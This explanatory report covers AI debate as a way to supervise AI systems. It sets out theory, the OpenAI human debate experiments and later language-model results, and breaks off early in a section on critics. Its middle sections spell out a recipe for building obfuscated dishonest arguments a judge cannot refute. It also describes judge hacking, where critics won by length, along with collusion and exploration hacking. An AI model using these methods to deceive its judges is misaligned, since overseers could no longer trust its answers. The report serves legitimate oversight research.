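# Failures of AI debate that current language-model experiments cannot show

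## How AI debate works and what an experiment on it can detect

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check. Two systems argue for opposing answers to a question, or one defends an answer while the other attacks it, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, decides who won. During training, the verdict also serves as the reward, so the systems learn whatever wins debates. Supporters hope that telling the truth wins, but theory predicts several ways in which it would not. Researchers disagree about whether the experiments run so far on language models could have revealed those failures.

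*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method and sorted tasks by how hard they are to supervise. A person can demonstrate some tasks, and can recognise when a machine does others well without being able to perform them, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. In even harder tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice, so human feedback rewards whatever looks right. A second AI system could point out flaws, but its criticism might also be flawed, and so might the reply. In a debate, the systems continue this exchange until the disagreement is small enough for the judge to settle.

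*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a more current example, in which an AI agent carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science and hands over a paper. The agent may have computed hundreds of statistics and built the paper around the most surprising one, and even an expert would find it very hard to judge the paper directly.

### The game

Both agents see the question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads everything and picks a winner, perhaps having been told to favour whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, and the agents train by self-play, as Go programs do. After training, the operator can skip the debate and take the opening answer. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the paper, likens the agents to expert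 witnesses arguing before a jury that knows less than they do.

In the original game, each agent chooses which answer to defend, and both may choose the same one. Experimenters often assign the sides instead, as Irving and colleagues did in their own first test. The honest debater then defends the correct answer, and the dishonest debater defends an incorrect one.

One of the 2018 examples, counting the prime numbers below some limit, shows how a debate can expose a lie. Testing whether a single number is prime is easy, but counting all the primes takes far too long when the limit is large. In a small version, there are six primes among the numbers from 0 to 15 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice, the dishonest debater, claims that there are seven.

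1. Alice must say how her seven primes divide between the two halves of the range. She puts four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Bob, the honest debater, disputes the upper half, which really holds two.
2. She splits her three into one from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob disputes the two.
3. She splits those into one from 12 to 13 and one from 14 to 15. Bob disputes the last pair.
4. She now has to say which of 14 and 15 is prime, and picks 15. The judge divides 15 by 3, and Alice loses.

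Alice's figures add up at every stage, so the judge could not have caught her by arithmetic alone. She is caught because a false total requires at least one false half, and Bob always picks a false one. The judge has done only a few additions and tested one number. Doubling the range would add only one more step. If Alice had given the correct total, six, Bob would have had nothing false to point to.

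The proposal depends on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A liar has to answer every challenge with statements that fit the facts and each other, while the honest debater needs to expose only one that does not. This works only if the judge treats one exposed flaw as enough to lose, however good the liar's other points were. Irving and colleagues called the claim empirical, and it is false in some simple settings. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, analysed a toy model in which debaters reveal facts one at a time to a judge with limited patience. If an answer is right only when every fact on a long list holds, the honest debater has to show the entire list. The dishonest debater can win by not helping, because the judge's patience may run out before the list is complete.

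### What the mathematics promises

The best-known argument for debate comes from complexity theory, which classes problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. H alone can solve the problems in the class P. If a single agent supplies evidence for H to check, H can answer questions in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify once found.

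An opponent extends it further. In a debate of two statements, Alice wins on question q if she can find a statement x such that H still accepts after every possible reply y:

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

Each further turn adds another "there exists" or "for all". If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a turn limit, as well as the prime count. This is because, by a textbook theorem, any PSPACE problem can be written as a chain of alternating "there exists" and "for all" of this kind, and the chain is true exactly when the player who moves first has a winning strategy.

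The result assumes that the judge never errs and that the debaters have unlimited computing power. The second assumption matters more for what follows. Bob beat Alice because he knew which half of each range held the false count. With sixteen numbers, he could find this out by counting. For numbers of up to n bits, the best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2 to the power n/2 steps, which is too many for any existing computer when n is 200. With realistic computing power, Bob might be certain that Alice's total was wrong but not know which half to dispute.

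Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, recall a hope that AI systems with limited computing power would hold compact representations of hard problems and could unpack for the judge only the parts in dispute. After running debates between people, they called this hope overly optimistic. They concluded that if the honest debater has limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that this debater has the resources to verify. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, still described it as unclear whether debate works when the debaters have limited computing power.

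Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, also object that the existence of a winning strategy does not mean training will find it, which OpenAI had conceded in 2018. They also doubt that future AI will solve the hardest PSPACE problems, and think its advantage over people more likely lies in what it has learned about the world. Their model also shows why the assumption of a faultless judge matters. For some problems, a learner can succeed with d mistakes when every verdict is right, but k wrong verdicts force mistakes on the order of d times k. The PSPACE theorem is therefore best read as it was intended, as an analogy suggesting that a weak judge need not be what limits supervision. It tells us little about how a trained language model will behave when a fallible person is judging.

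Theorists judge debate rules by two properties. *Completeness* means that a debater with a true claim can win whatever the opponent does. *Soundness* means that an opponent can defeat a false claim whatever its defender does. Neither definition limits how much computation the debaters need. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) adds a limit by requiring the honest debater to win in polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

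### Stand-ins for a stronger debater

In 2018 few AI systems could outthink people, so Irving and colleagues gave their debaters more knowledge than the judge instead of more ability. The debaters saw a whole handwritten digit and took turns revealing single pixels to the judge, an image classifier that saw nothing else. With six pixels, the classifier was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% of the time when two debaters, each committed to a digit in advance, chose them. This setup has an *information gap*, meaning that the debaters can see material that the judge cannot. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, created an information gap with text by using debaters who had read a short story and judges who had not.

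When there is an *ability gap*, the debaters know more than the judge, or reason or persuade better, even when they all see the same material. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) distinguishes this from a gap in access to information, and gives GPT-4-Turbo debaters before a GPT-3.5-Turbo judge as an example of an ability gap. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a larger Gemini model on the verdicts of a smaller one.

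A debater can close much of an information gap by quoting the right sentence, but quoting does not close a reasoning gap, because the judge still cannot follow the argument. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Irving asks, "What is the dimension along which the debaters know more?"

An experiment also needs a baseline to compare debate with. The usual one is *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong, with no opponent. Michael and colleagues used this baseline and assigned the consultant's answer at random, so half of all consultants argued for a false one. They meant this as a worst case of ordinary training on human ratings. Random assignment also makes consultancy easier to beat, so *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) doesn't force consultants to defend false answers. A win over consultancy is therefore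 weaker evidence for debate when the consultants' answers were assigned at random.

### The predicted failures, and when they would show

Theory predicts four failures. A dishonest debater may present an *obfuscated argument*, which supports a false conclusion and contains a flaw that neither debater can find with the effort available. It may rely on a *long-horizon claim*, which can be shown to be true or false only after a long time or a long chain of events, so the opponent has no decisive evidence to cite during the debate. It may win without being right by exploiting the judge's systematic errors, which *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) calls *judge hacking*. Finally, the debaters may cooperate when they are supposed to compete, either openly or by leaving things unsaid, which is called *collusion*.

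The 2018 paper considers precursors of all four: a debater too strong for its opponent to refute, a coin flip that nobody reveals, text that manipulates the judge, and agents that back each other's lies once the reward is no longer zero-sum.

Finding one of these failures in an experiment is evidence whatever the set-up, but finding none is reassuring only to the extent that the failures could have occurred and someone could have recognised them. That requires four conditions. Researchers have raised most of them separately, but the grouping is this report's own.

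**An experiment can show a predicted failure only if the debater is able to make the move that causes it.** When Michael and colleagues used GPT-4 as the debater in 2023, they found no difference between debate and consultancy, and suggested that the model might lack human-level skill at deceiving and arguing. Debaters have since become far more capable, but the same reasoning still applies to each predicted failure, because a model can write fluent, persuasive prose and still be unable to build a long argument whose flaw an equally capable opponent would miss.

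**The model must be under pressure to find the winning strategy.** An *inference-only experiment* prompts existing models to debate without training them to win, so they are under little pressure to find an unusual winning strategy. In early training runs by Kenton and colleagues, which set no limit on length, the critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. They now think judge hacking is probably the default outcome unless the rules restrain the players. Even training may not be enough. Buhl and colleagues warn of *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying certain winning strategies so that training never reinforces them, and they know of no robust way to rule it out.

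**The task must allow the failure to occur.** In Kovařík and Carey's model, if an answer depends on no more facts than one debater has turns, either debater can lay out everything relevant, and optimal play gives the truth. On such a task, even a very skilled debater cannot produce an argument too complex to refute. Michael and colleagues excluded questions that a quotation of a sentence or two would settle, but all the evidence for each question was still in a single story of about 28,000 characters. Other failures require different kinds of tasks. For instance, a failure that depends on claims only time can test cannot occur in a debate about a mathematics problem with a known answer.

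**An experiment needs an answer key that can distinguish the failure from ordinary error.** Kenton and colleagues used reference answers to their mathematics problems only for measurement, not for debate training. In their comparison runs, where a single model faced the judge with no critic, the reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. Without the reference answers, the rising reward would have looked like progress. But reference answers show only that a verdict was wrong, and the cause may be an ordinary mistake. Michael and colleagues examined the mistaken verdicts in their human debates and found that in 46% the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, and that in 33% the judge had stopped too early. To attribute a wrong verdict to an obfuscated argument, an experimenter would have to know where the flaw was and have grounds for thinking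 that the honest debater could not have found it.

Relying on answer keys also limits which tasks researchers can study. As Kenton and colleagues point out, a developer who had correct answers for a task would train on them directly and would not need a judge. Experiments with an answer key therefore use tasks for which debate is not needed. Applying their results to open-ended research or the review of long documents requires a further inference that cannot be checked against the key.

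## Arguments that both debaters know are wrong but neither can refute

Obfuscated arguments first appeared in practice in debates between people. In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI began running debates with humans in every role. The team reasoned that if a set of rules could not get honest answers from a human physicist, it would probably not get them from a machine that knew more physics than any human. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the first six months of the work. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano published an account of obfuscated arguments, the one problem their rules had not fixed.

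### Physics puzzles before lay judges

The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that demand careful thought but little mathematics. In one, a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts, and the reader must say whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same. The team looked for puzzles that its debaters understood thoroughly, that smart, attentive judges often got wrong, and that no single decisive argument would settle. A question about slinkies was a problem because videos showed clearly what the slinky did, but nobody on the team could explain why. They did not expect debate to work when a debater's only reason was having seen the result.

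Debaters and judges read the same puzzle, but the debaters knew more physics, so this was an ability gap. The first judges were workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who read finished transcripts and tended to rush. More careful judges, who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate, still did not reliably pick the right answer. Later the team accepted only judges who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong.

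The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes, a much higher bar than beating a baseline by a statistically significant margin. It chose this target because it wanted rules that gave honesty a clear, systematic advantage, and because it could see quickly whether a new rule had helped. In August 2020, Barnes advertised in *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* for people to play the dishonest side against trained honest debaters. She wanted applicants who knew physics, were "very good at argumentation and deception" and believed that a dishonest strategy ought to win.

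### Tricks that new rules stopped

In the early free-text debates, the dishonest debater often won by evasion. When asked whether the answer would still hold if the density of the ice varied, one debater pretended not to understand and asked a new question instead. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered, so the team divided debates into structured rounds. Each debater gives a *decomposition*, a few short subclaims that it says together establish its answer, and objects to parts of the other's. The next round deals with a single disputed point, and whoever wins the last and narrowest round wins the debate.

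Short claims are easy to make ambiguous. In a debate about a melting iceberg with air inside it, the dishonest debater argued that the iceberg's displacement increases when the air escapes, so the water spills over. The displacement does increase if "the iceberg" means only the ice, but this does not imply that the water spills. If the phrase means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill, but the displacement does not increase. Whichever step the honest debater attacked, the dishonest debater could choose the reading that made that step correct.

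The remedy was *cross-examination*. The system saves a copy of a debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy has no information about which step is under attack, so it cannot choose whichever meaning is convenient. Nobody can copy a person, so the human debaters approximated the rule; for example, if an answer surprised them, they could return to the earlier round and replay the debate from there.

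A debater could prolong a debate indefinitely by returning to the same point, so another rule deducted a small part of a debater's score each time it chose the next topic. An honest debater who knows where the flaw lies loses little under this rule, because it needs only a few choices to reach a round that it will win. A debater could also make claims that were each true but misleading together, so the rules let the opponent dispute the inference as well as the claims.

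These rules help an honest debater who can identify the false step. Barnes could not do so when she argued both sides of a puzzle about water squirting from two pipes. She was confident that without friction the two jets must reach equally far, since any difference would allow a perpetual motion machine. But Bernoulli's principle, by which pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, seemed to show that one jet would go farther. She was fairly sure that this second argument, which she had written herself, was wrong, but she could not find the mistake.

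A judge could have preferred the perpetual motion argument for being simpler, but only by weighing two large arguments against each other in a field the judge does not understand, which debate is meant to avoid.

### A number that nobody can factor

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a number of 2,048 binary digits. It is the product of two large primes, and no known method could find them in a feasible time. The debaters are asked whether the number has any prime factors other than itself.

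1. The honest debater says that it has. A primality test, which can show quickly that a number is not prime without finding its factors, gives that result. The debater adds a proof that the test is reliable: a certain lemma is true, and the lemma implies that the test is always right.
2. The dishonest debater says that there are no factors. It picks a value X so that, as far as either debater can tell, a factor is as likely to lie below X as above it. It then makes two claims: no prime factor is smaller than X, and none is larger.
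3. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but not which. If it could always tell, it could narrow the range again and again until it had found a factor.
4. The dishonest debater replies in kind. It asserts that the proof about the primality test contains a mistake, and that it cannot tell which step is wrong.
5. Both sides go on splitting their claims. Each line of dispute ends in a small claim that one debater asserts and the other calls very probably true. In the honest argument every such claim is true. In the dishonest argument nearly every one is, and the debate will hardly ever arrive at an exception.

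The 2024 post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes the same trick with many ranges instead of two. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into a long list of intervals and claims that none contains an actual factor. At most two of these claims are false, and the honest debater has no better way to find them than to check the whole list.

Barnes and Christiano do not think this trick would work. The honest debater could persuade the judge that checking the proof of a primality test is far easier than factoring a huge number. If a capable opponent finds no mistake in a short proof, there probably is none, but failing to find a factor of RSA-2048 is no evidence that it has none. Judges could learn to recognise and reject arguments of this type. The danger comes from dishonest arguments that look like ordinary reasoning, and Barnes and Christiano believed they could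 construct one for every physics question they were studying.

### The recipe

Their method needs no cryptography and no knowledge of where the flaw will end up:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend, which may be false.
2. Choose a related subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if your answer is wrong. It should sound like something an honest debater would say, and it should be substantial enough that, if it were false, assuming it would help your case.
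3. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies your answer.
4. Defend each of those two statements in the same way, and repeat.

After many repetitions, either the answer was true all along or the debater has collected a stock of false but plausible assumptions, from which it can easily defend a false answer. Barnes and Christiano give a version in formal logic that shows where the error goes. Let F be the false conclusion, and let A, B and C be unrelated statements that are each 50% likely to be true. In logic, "B implies A" is false only when B is true and A is false. The debater supports F with two claims, "A" and "A implies F". It supports the first of these with "B implies A" and "(B implies A) implies A", and treats the second in the same way, using C. Exactly one of the resulting four claims is false:

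| The facts | The false claim |
|---|---|
| A true, C true | C implies (A implies F) |
| A true, C false | (C implies (A implies F)) implies (A implies F) |
| A false, B true | B implies A |
| A false, B false | (B implies A) implies A |

The four cases are equally likely, so a debater who does not know whether A, B and C are true can only guess, with a one in four chance of being right. Each further layer doubles the number of claims, but exactly one is still false. After ten layers there are 1,024 claims, and the chance of guessing right is about one in a thousand.

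The prime-counting debate described earlier fails in a similar way if Bob, like Alice, can count primes exactly only in short ranges and has to estimate the number in long ones. Suppose Alice's total is eight too high. She estimates the number in each half of the range and splits the excess evenly between them. Bob has the same estimates and no reason to prefer one half, so he chooses at random, and each choice discards about half of the excess. After ten choices, the chance that the remaining range contains any of the eight errors is about 1 in 128. Alice's figure is therefore probably correct by the time the range is short enough to count.

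The trick works between equally able debaters because Alice does not know where the errors are either. The two debaters would normally be copies of one model, so if one copy knowingly planted a flaw, the other could find it, and cross-examination could expose a lie about it. Cross-examination cannot reveal where the errors are if neither copy knows.

### What the judge sees

An honest debater with a long argument is in a similar position, because the dishonest debater can say that any long argument must contain a mistake somewhere. The judge then reads a complicated argument that one debater calls very probably sound and the other calls very probably flawed, and nobody can point to the flaw. Checking a single step is unlikely to help the judge tell an honest argument from a dishonest one, because the step will be right in the honest argument and almost certainly right in the dishonest one.

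Barnes and Christiano drew some of the honest arguments as trees, with the answer at the top and subclaims branching out below. Less than half of the tree for one puzzle already contained around 30 claims. At the ends of the branches, where the judge would have to decide, the widest disagreement was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. To favour the honest debater, the judge would often have to be at least 99% sure of a statement about unfamiliar physics, which they think is probably too much to ask.

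Small disagreements over single steps can add up to a large disagreement over the conclusion. If an argument needs all 30 of its steps to be true, and each independently has a 96% chance of being true, the argument has only a 29% chance of being sound. The dishonest debater can therefore concede that nearly every step is probably right and still reject the conclusion. Finding that one step is true hardly helps the judge, because both debaters expected it to be true.

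Honest arguments can be as long as obfuscated ones, and they can also differ from the reasoning that led the debater to its answer, so neither feature is a reliable sign of obfuscation. A physicist who solved a puzzle by intuition has to replace it with steps that a layperson can follow, and the result may be long, with many points at which one error would ruin it. A reader of the post suggested a second debate about whether an argument was suspicious. The reply was that this was the obvious next step, but that it was doubtful an expert could explain the suspicion to the judge. The suspicion may rest only on a feeling, developed over many physics problems, that one approach gets messy and another stays clean.

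A judge who cannot tell obfuscated arguments from sound ones risks one of two errors. If the judge accepts every argument that the opponent fails to refute, false answers can win, which is a failure of soundness. Rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated keeps out false answers but also many true ones, which is a failure of completeness. Barnes said in 2025 that she had always seen the problem as one of completeness. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes rules meant to prevent it.

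### How many flaws a spot check finds

When the honest debater does not know where to look, the choice of which claim to dispute is no better than a random check. How well that works depends on how many flaws the argument contains. For an argument of N steps with k flawed ones, of which the judge checks n at random, the chance of finding at least one flaw is approximately

1 − (1 − k/N)ⁿ

Take an argument of 1,000 steps, of which the judge checks 20:

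| Flawed steps among the 1,000 | Chance that 20 checks find at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 50 | 65% |
| 200 | 99% |

A judge who checks steps at random in a 1,000-step argument would have to check 900 of them to have a 90% chance of finding a flaw if there is only one, but only 11 if there are 200.

An argument is *stable* if its conclusion stays true despite small errors in a few of its steps. A false conclusion then requires many errors, so checking a small random sample of steps will probably find one. In a *sensitive* argument, such as a proof in which every line has to be right, one error is enough to make the conclusion false, and random checks will probably miss it. Barnes and Christiano therefore think a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for random search to find a single flaw, or robust enough that it fails only when many steps are wrong.

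Debate was meant to find a false claim without checking most of the steps in an argument. An honest debater who knows the right branch at every fork can lead the judge to the one false claim among 1,024 in ten moves. Without that knowledge, the debate rules provide no benefit. Barnes and Christiano point out that if there is enough computing power to check most of the steps, the debaters might as well write out their arguments in full and let a model trained to imitate a human checker read them.

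### What limited debaters can establish

Cross-examination at first seemed to make debate more powerful. Without it, debate cannot go beyond PSPACE, because the transcript has to be short enough for the judge to read. If a computation has states too large to write in the transcript, the dishonest debater can describe them vaguely and later change what the description means. Cross-examination lets the honest debater ask an earlier copy of the dishonest one about any detail of any state, which in effect commits that copy to every detail. In theory, this extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time, even if the solutions are exponentially long.

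Like the PSPACE result, this result requires debaters with unlimited computing power. For polynomial-time debaters, Barnes and Christiano put the limit at a class called MA, after Merlin and Arthur. Merlin supplies one proof of polynomial length, and Arthur checks it in polynomial time using random choices. MA is close to NP, so debate between polynomial-time debaters loses most of the computational power that the opponent added in the original theory.

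One reader of the 2020 post proposed making both debaters write out their whole arguments before the debate and letting each quote the other's contradictions. According to the reply, this would work only for arguments short enough to write down, which would again limit debate to problems in the complexity class MA.

The restriction matters when an AI system knows something that has no short argument a person could check. Barnes and Christiano think even human experts often have knowledge like this. An expert can often be justified in 90% confidence without being able to write out, in reasonable time, an argument that justifies the same confidence in steps a layperson can verify. The expert has concepts that make the reasoning compact, and may trust those concepts because of long experience rather than proof.

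In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes gave the example of a debater who claims that a physics problem is best solved using conservation of energy, because this has worked better on past problems than adding up forces. The opponent claims the reverse. In principle, the first debater could state how well the method did on each half of its training data and ask the opponent to challenge one of the figures. But an efficient learner retains only a preference for the method, without the past results that produced it, so neither debater could say which figure was wrong.

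*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes the same gap by counting steps. Suppose an AI system reaches an answer in 1,000 steps of its own, each of which unpacks into 1,000 steps that a person can check. The complete human-readable argument then has a million steps. A debate could avoid writing out most of them. The first debater lists its 1,000 steps, the opponent picks a false one, and the first debater unpacks only that one, for a total of 2,000 steps. But if the opponent doesn't know which step is false, it may have to unpack all of them, which takes the full million steps.

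### How firmly the experiments establish the problem

The theoretical difficulty was known before 2020. Barnes and Christiano added the observation that people arguing in ordinary language could create it often, and in a form that was hard to tell from honest argument. The evidence for this is thin. Their acknowledgements name four people who took part in many debates, along with four contractors, and the 2020 advertisement described a plan to pilot the test with only a small number of dishonest debaters. They published example arguments but did not report how often the tactic defeated a trained honest debater.

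Barnes told Filan that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" that the strategy works. They had written a number of these arguments, "eyeballed" them and judged that a practised debater could get good at producing more. A reader who asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws was told that nobody had tested this systematically. It was also less clear that obfuscation helped in free-text debates, because a dishonest debater could already win those through evasion and ambiguity. But people may be bad at the strategy, and a model trained on many debates might be better at it, so rare success among humans would not be very reassuring.

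The recipe may be less general than it looks. It needs subclaims that are plausible, relevant and uncertain to both debaters, and it must spread the doubt so evenly that no branch looks worse than another. This is easy with the factors of a large number, but a reader of *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suspected that it is often hard elsewhere, because a long false story soon contradicts itself. In a 2025 comment on the post *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Barnes called it "definitely plausible" that her recipe does not work for arbitrary claims, given fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is organised.

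She also conceded that the honest debaters in her experiments may have used the wrong tactics. If they had relied more on independent lines of evidence, their arguments might have been more stable, and the judge could have trusted them without checking every step. She still thought exceptions were easy to find, such as a model that has learned to translate without seeing paired sentences in the two languages, but acknowledged that they might be relatively rare.

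## The view that the experiments so far support debate

Supporters of debate can accept that obfuscated arguments exist and still ask how often a debater would manage to build one. They point out that in experiments with language models, the honest side has had the advantage wherever the debaters argued competently, and judges have often become more accurate as debaters became more persuasive. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael, first author of the 2023 experiments with human debaters, described the pattern that supporters hope for: "as you optimize the objective, truthfulness gets better."

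Much of this evidence dates from 2022 to 2024 and comes from models that are now obsolete, so its figures are out of date. Follow-up experiments in 2025 and 2026 used far stronger models. Their results support some of the earlier findings but also suggest that the benefit of debate depends on conditions that the first experiments could not separate.

### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

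Most of the early experiments used QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about long passages. On its hard questions, most readers choose wrongly after 45 seconds with the text, while readers with unlimited time choose correctly. Experimenters usually keep the right answer and one tempting wrong answer, and assign a debater to defend each.

The first results were negative. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues reported in *Two-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* that people did about equally well with and without the debaters' arguments. In an earlier test, a single turn of arguments had not helped either.

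Michael and colleagues had more success a year later. Their 19 participants included 12 members of New York University's debate team, and judges could question the debaters and decide when to stop. A judge's score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge had asked for another round. The formula rewards judges for reporting their real confidence and for stopping once another round is unlikely to teach them much. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, although the debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average. Because some questions were ambiguous or had faulty answer keys, the team estimated that even a perfect judge would reach only about 92.5%.

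The claim that competence favours honesty comes from the same experiment. When GPT-4 argued in place of people, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. Replacing GPT-4 with skilled humans raised accuracy in debate and lowered it in consultancy. Dishonest human consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4. Judges were more accurate when GPT-4 was lying than when it was telling the truth, perhaps because its clumsy lies showed which answer it had to defend. Supporters conclude that an opposing debater helps the judge more as liars become more skilled.

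The results are consistent with that conclusion but do not establish it. The gap between human debate and human consultancy was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but the GPT-4 results were not statistically distinguishable from either. GPT-4 also used the story poorly. In debates, 35% of the material it quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people. Parrish and colleagues had also used human debaters and found no benefit, so the later ten-point lead over consultancy cannot be due simply to replacing machines with people. The format, the judges' role and the debaters' experience all differed between the two studies.

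The mistaken verdicts in the human debates offer some further support. Of about two dozen, Michael and colleagues tagged only one (4%) as hard for even an attentive judge to follow. Far more often, the judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater (38%) or followed a false intuition that the dishonest debater had encouraged (29%). Better judges and debaters could plausibly reduce such mistakes. However, Michael and colleagues cautioned that there might be strong dishonest strategies their debaters had not discovered.

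### More persuasive debaters and more accurate judges

For debate to work as a training method, judges must stay accurate as the debaters get better at winning. Anthropic tested this in 2023 with versions of Claude 2. For each question about a story, two copies each wrote a single statement without seeing the other's, and a program checked their quotations against the text. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the statement the judge preferred and penalised the other. Meanwhile, the judge, also a version of Claude 2, learned from the correct answers to the training questions.

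On 500 questions held back from training, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 training steps. A judge that trained on the same questions but saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. Each figure averages over the same range of debaters, so the improvement came from training the judge. For a given judge, stronger debaters did not greatly change accuracy, which Anthropic's update attributed to the models' limited ability. Accuracy also depended heavily on the two sides being equally strong, so a persuasive dishonest debater could lower it substantially when facing a weaker honest one.

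Khan and colleagues found the effect Anthropic had looked for in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They built 23 debaters of varying skill from GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and Mixtral. One way they made a debater more persuasive was *best-of-N* selection, which samples N arguments and keeps the one a judge model finds most convincing. The debaters played each other and received Elo ratings, as in chess. Each then debated a copy of itself, and judges picked the right answer more often when the debater had a higher rating. The most persuasive debaters also had the largest advantage when defending the correct answer. With debate, model judges reached 76% accuracy and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% for judges who saw only the question and the two answers.

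The best-of-N finding is probably the strongest single result for the supportive view, because selecting arguments purely for persuasiveness also made the verdicts more accurate. But best-of-N can only choose among arguments that a model already produces. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael instead trained a model on debates of several turns against itself. They used a version of direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to produce the preferred output from each pair. Judges became more accurate as the debaters learned to win, but training consultants to persuade a judge brought no such improvement.

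All of these experiments hid a story from the judge, so they tested an information gap. They show that competition reveals hidden evidence, but they are weaker evidence that it helps a judge follow reasoning too difficult to follow alone.

### When the judge sees the same material

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared the two situations directly, using nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three of the tasks, only the debaters could read an article containing the evidence. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic, science and image questions, the judge and debaters saw the same material. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters, and the judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

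Debate beat consultancy with randomly assigned answers on every kind of task. The comparison with a judge who simply answered the question alone was less favourable:

| Judge | Article hidden from the judge | Same text for judge and debaters |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better with debate | Worse with debate |
| GPT-3.5 | Better with debate | Better with debate (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better with debate | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
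| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better with debate | Worse with debate |

Where debate helped judges who could not see the article, giving them the article helped more. Kenton and colleagues considered GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative judges, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn from a debate and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. With those two judges, debate helped little or not at all when the judge could see everything.

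They remained optimistic, and some of their results show why. All five debaters they measured were more persuasive when defending the correct answer. In a variant called *open debate*, one debater chose which answer to defend and the opponent took the other. When the chosen answer was wrong, judges noticed much more often than they did with a consultant who had made the same choice. This matters for training because a judge who goes along with a model's sincere mistakes will reinforce them. The team also suspected that the judge models had too little practice at judging debates, since developers train and test such models mainly on answering questions directly.

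The honest side's advantage has other possible explanations. A judge who can see the whole problem may already lean towards the right answer before reading any argument. Developers had also trained the debaters to be honest, which may have made them poor liars. Stronger debaters raised accuracy only slightly, and mainly when the article was hidden from the judge. Longer debates and best-of-four selection did not help, and Kenton and colleagues called both results mildly negative signs for debate as a training method.

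More recent experiments with human judges have been more encouraging. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19. Debate improved their accuracy by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports a similar contrast, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater and ten little-known topics in science or technology. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028), while consultancy made no significant difference. Neither the judges nor the debaters had a special text to consult, so this experiment tested an ability gap.

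The starting figure was low partly by design, because about half of the judges began with a false belief about the topic. Even after the debate, they were wrong more than 40% of the time. Among model judges, accuracy rose from about 85% to 90% for GPT-5.2 but fell from about 85% to 79% for Claude Sonnet 4, although the fall was not statistically significant.

### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, tries to explain why debate helps some judges and not others. A *proposer* writes a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argues for it. A *critic* then says whether it agrees, and the judge, who can see the problem and the solution, decides whether the solution is correct. The baseline has the same proposer but no critic.

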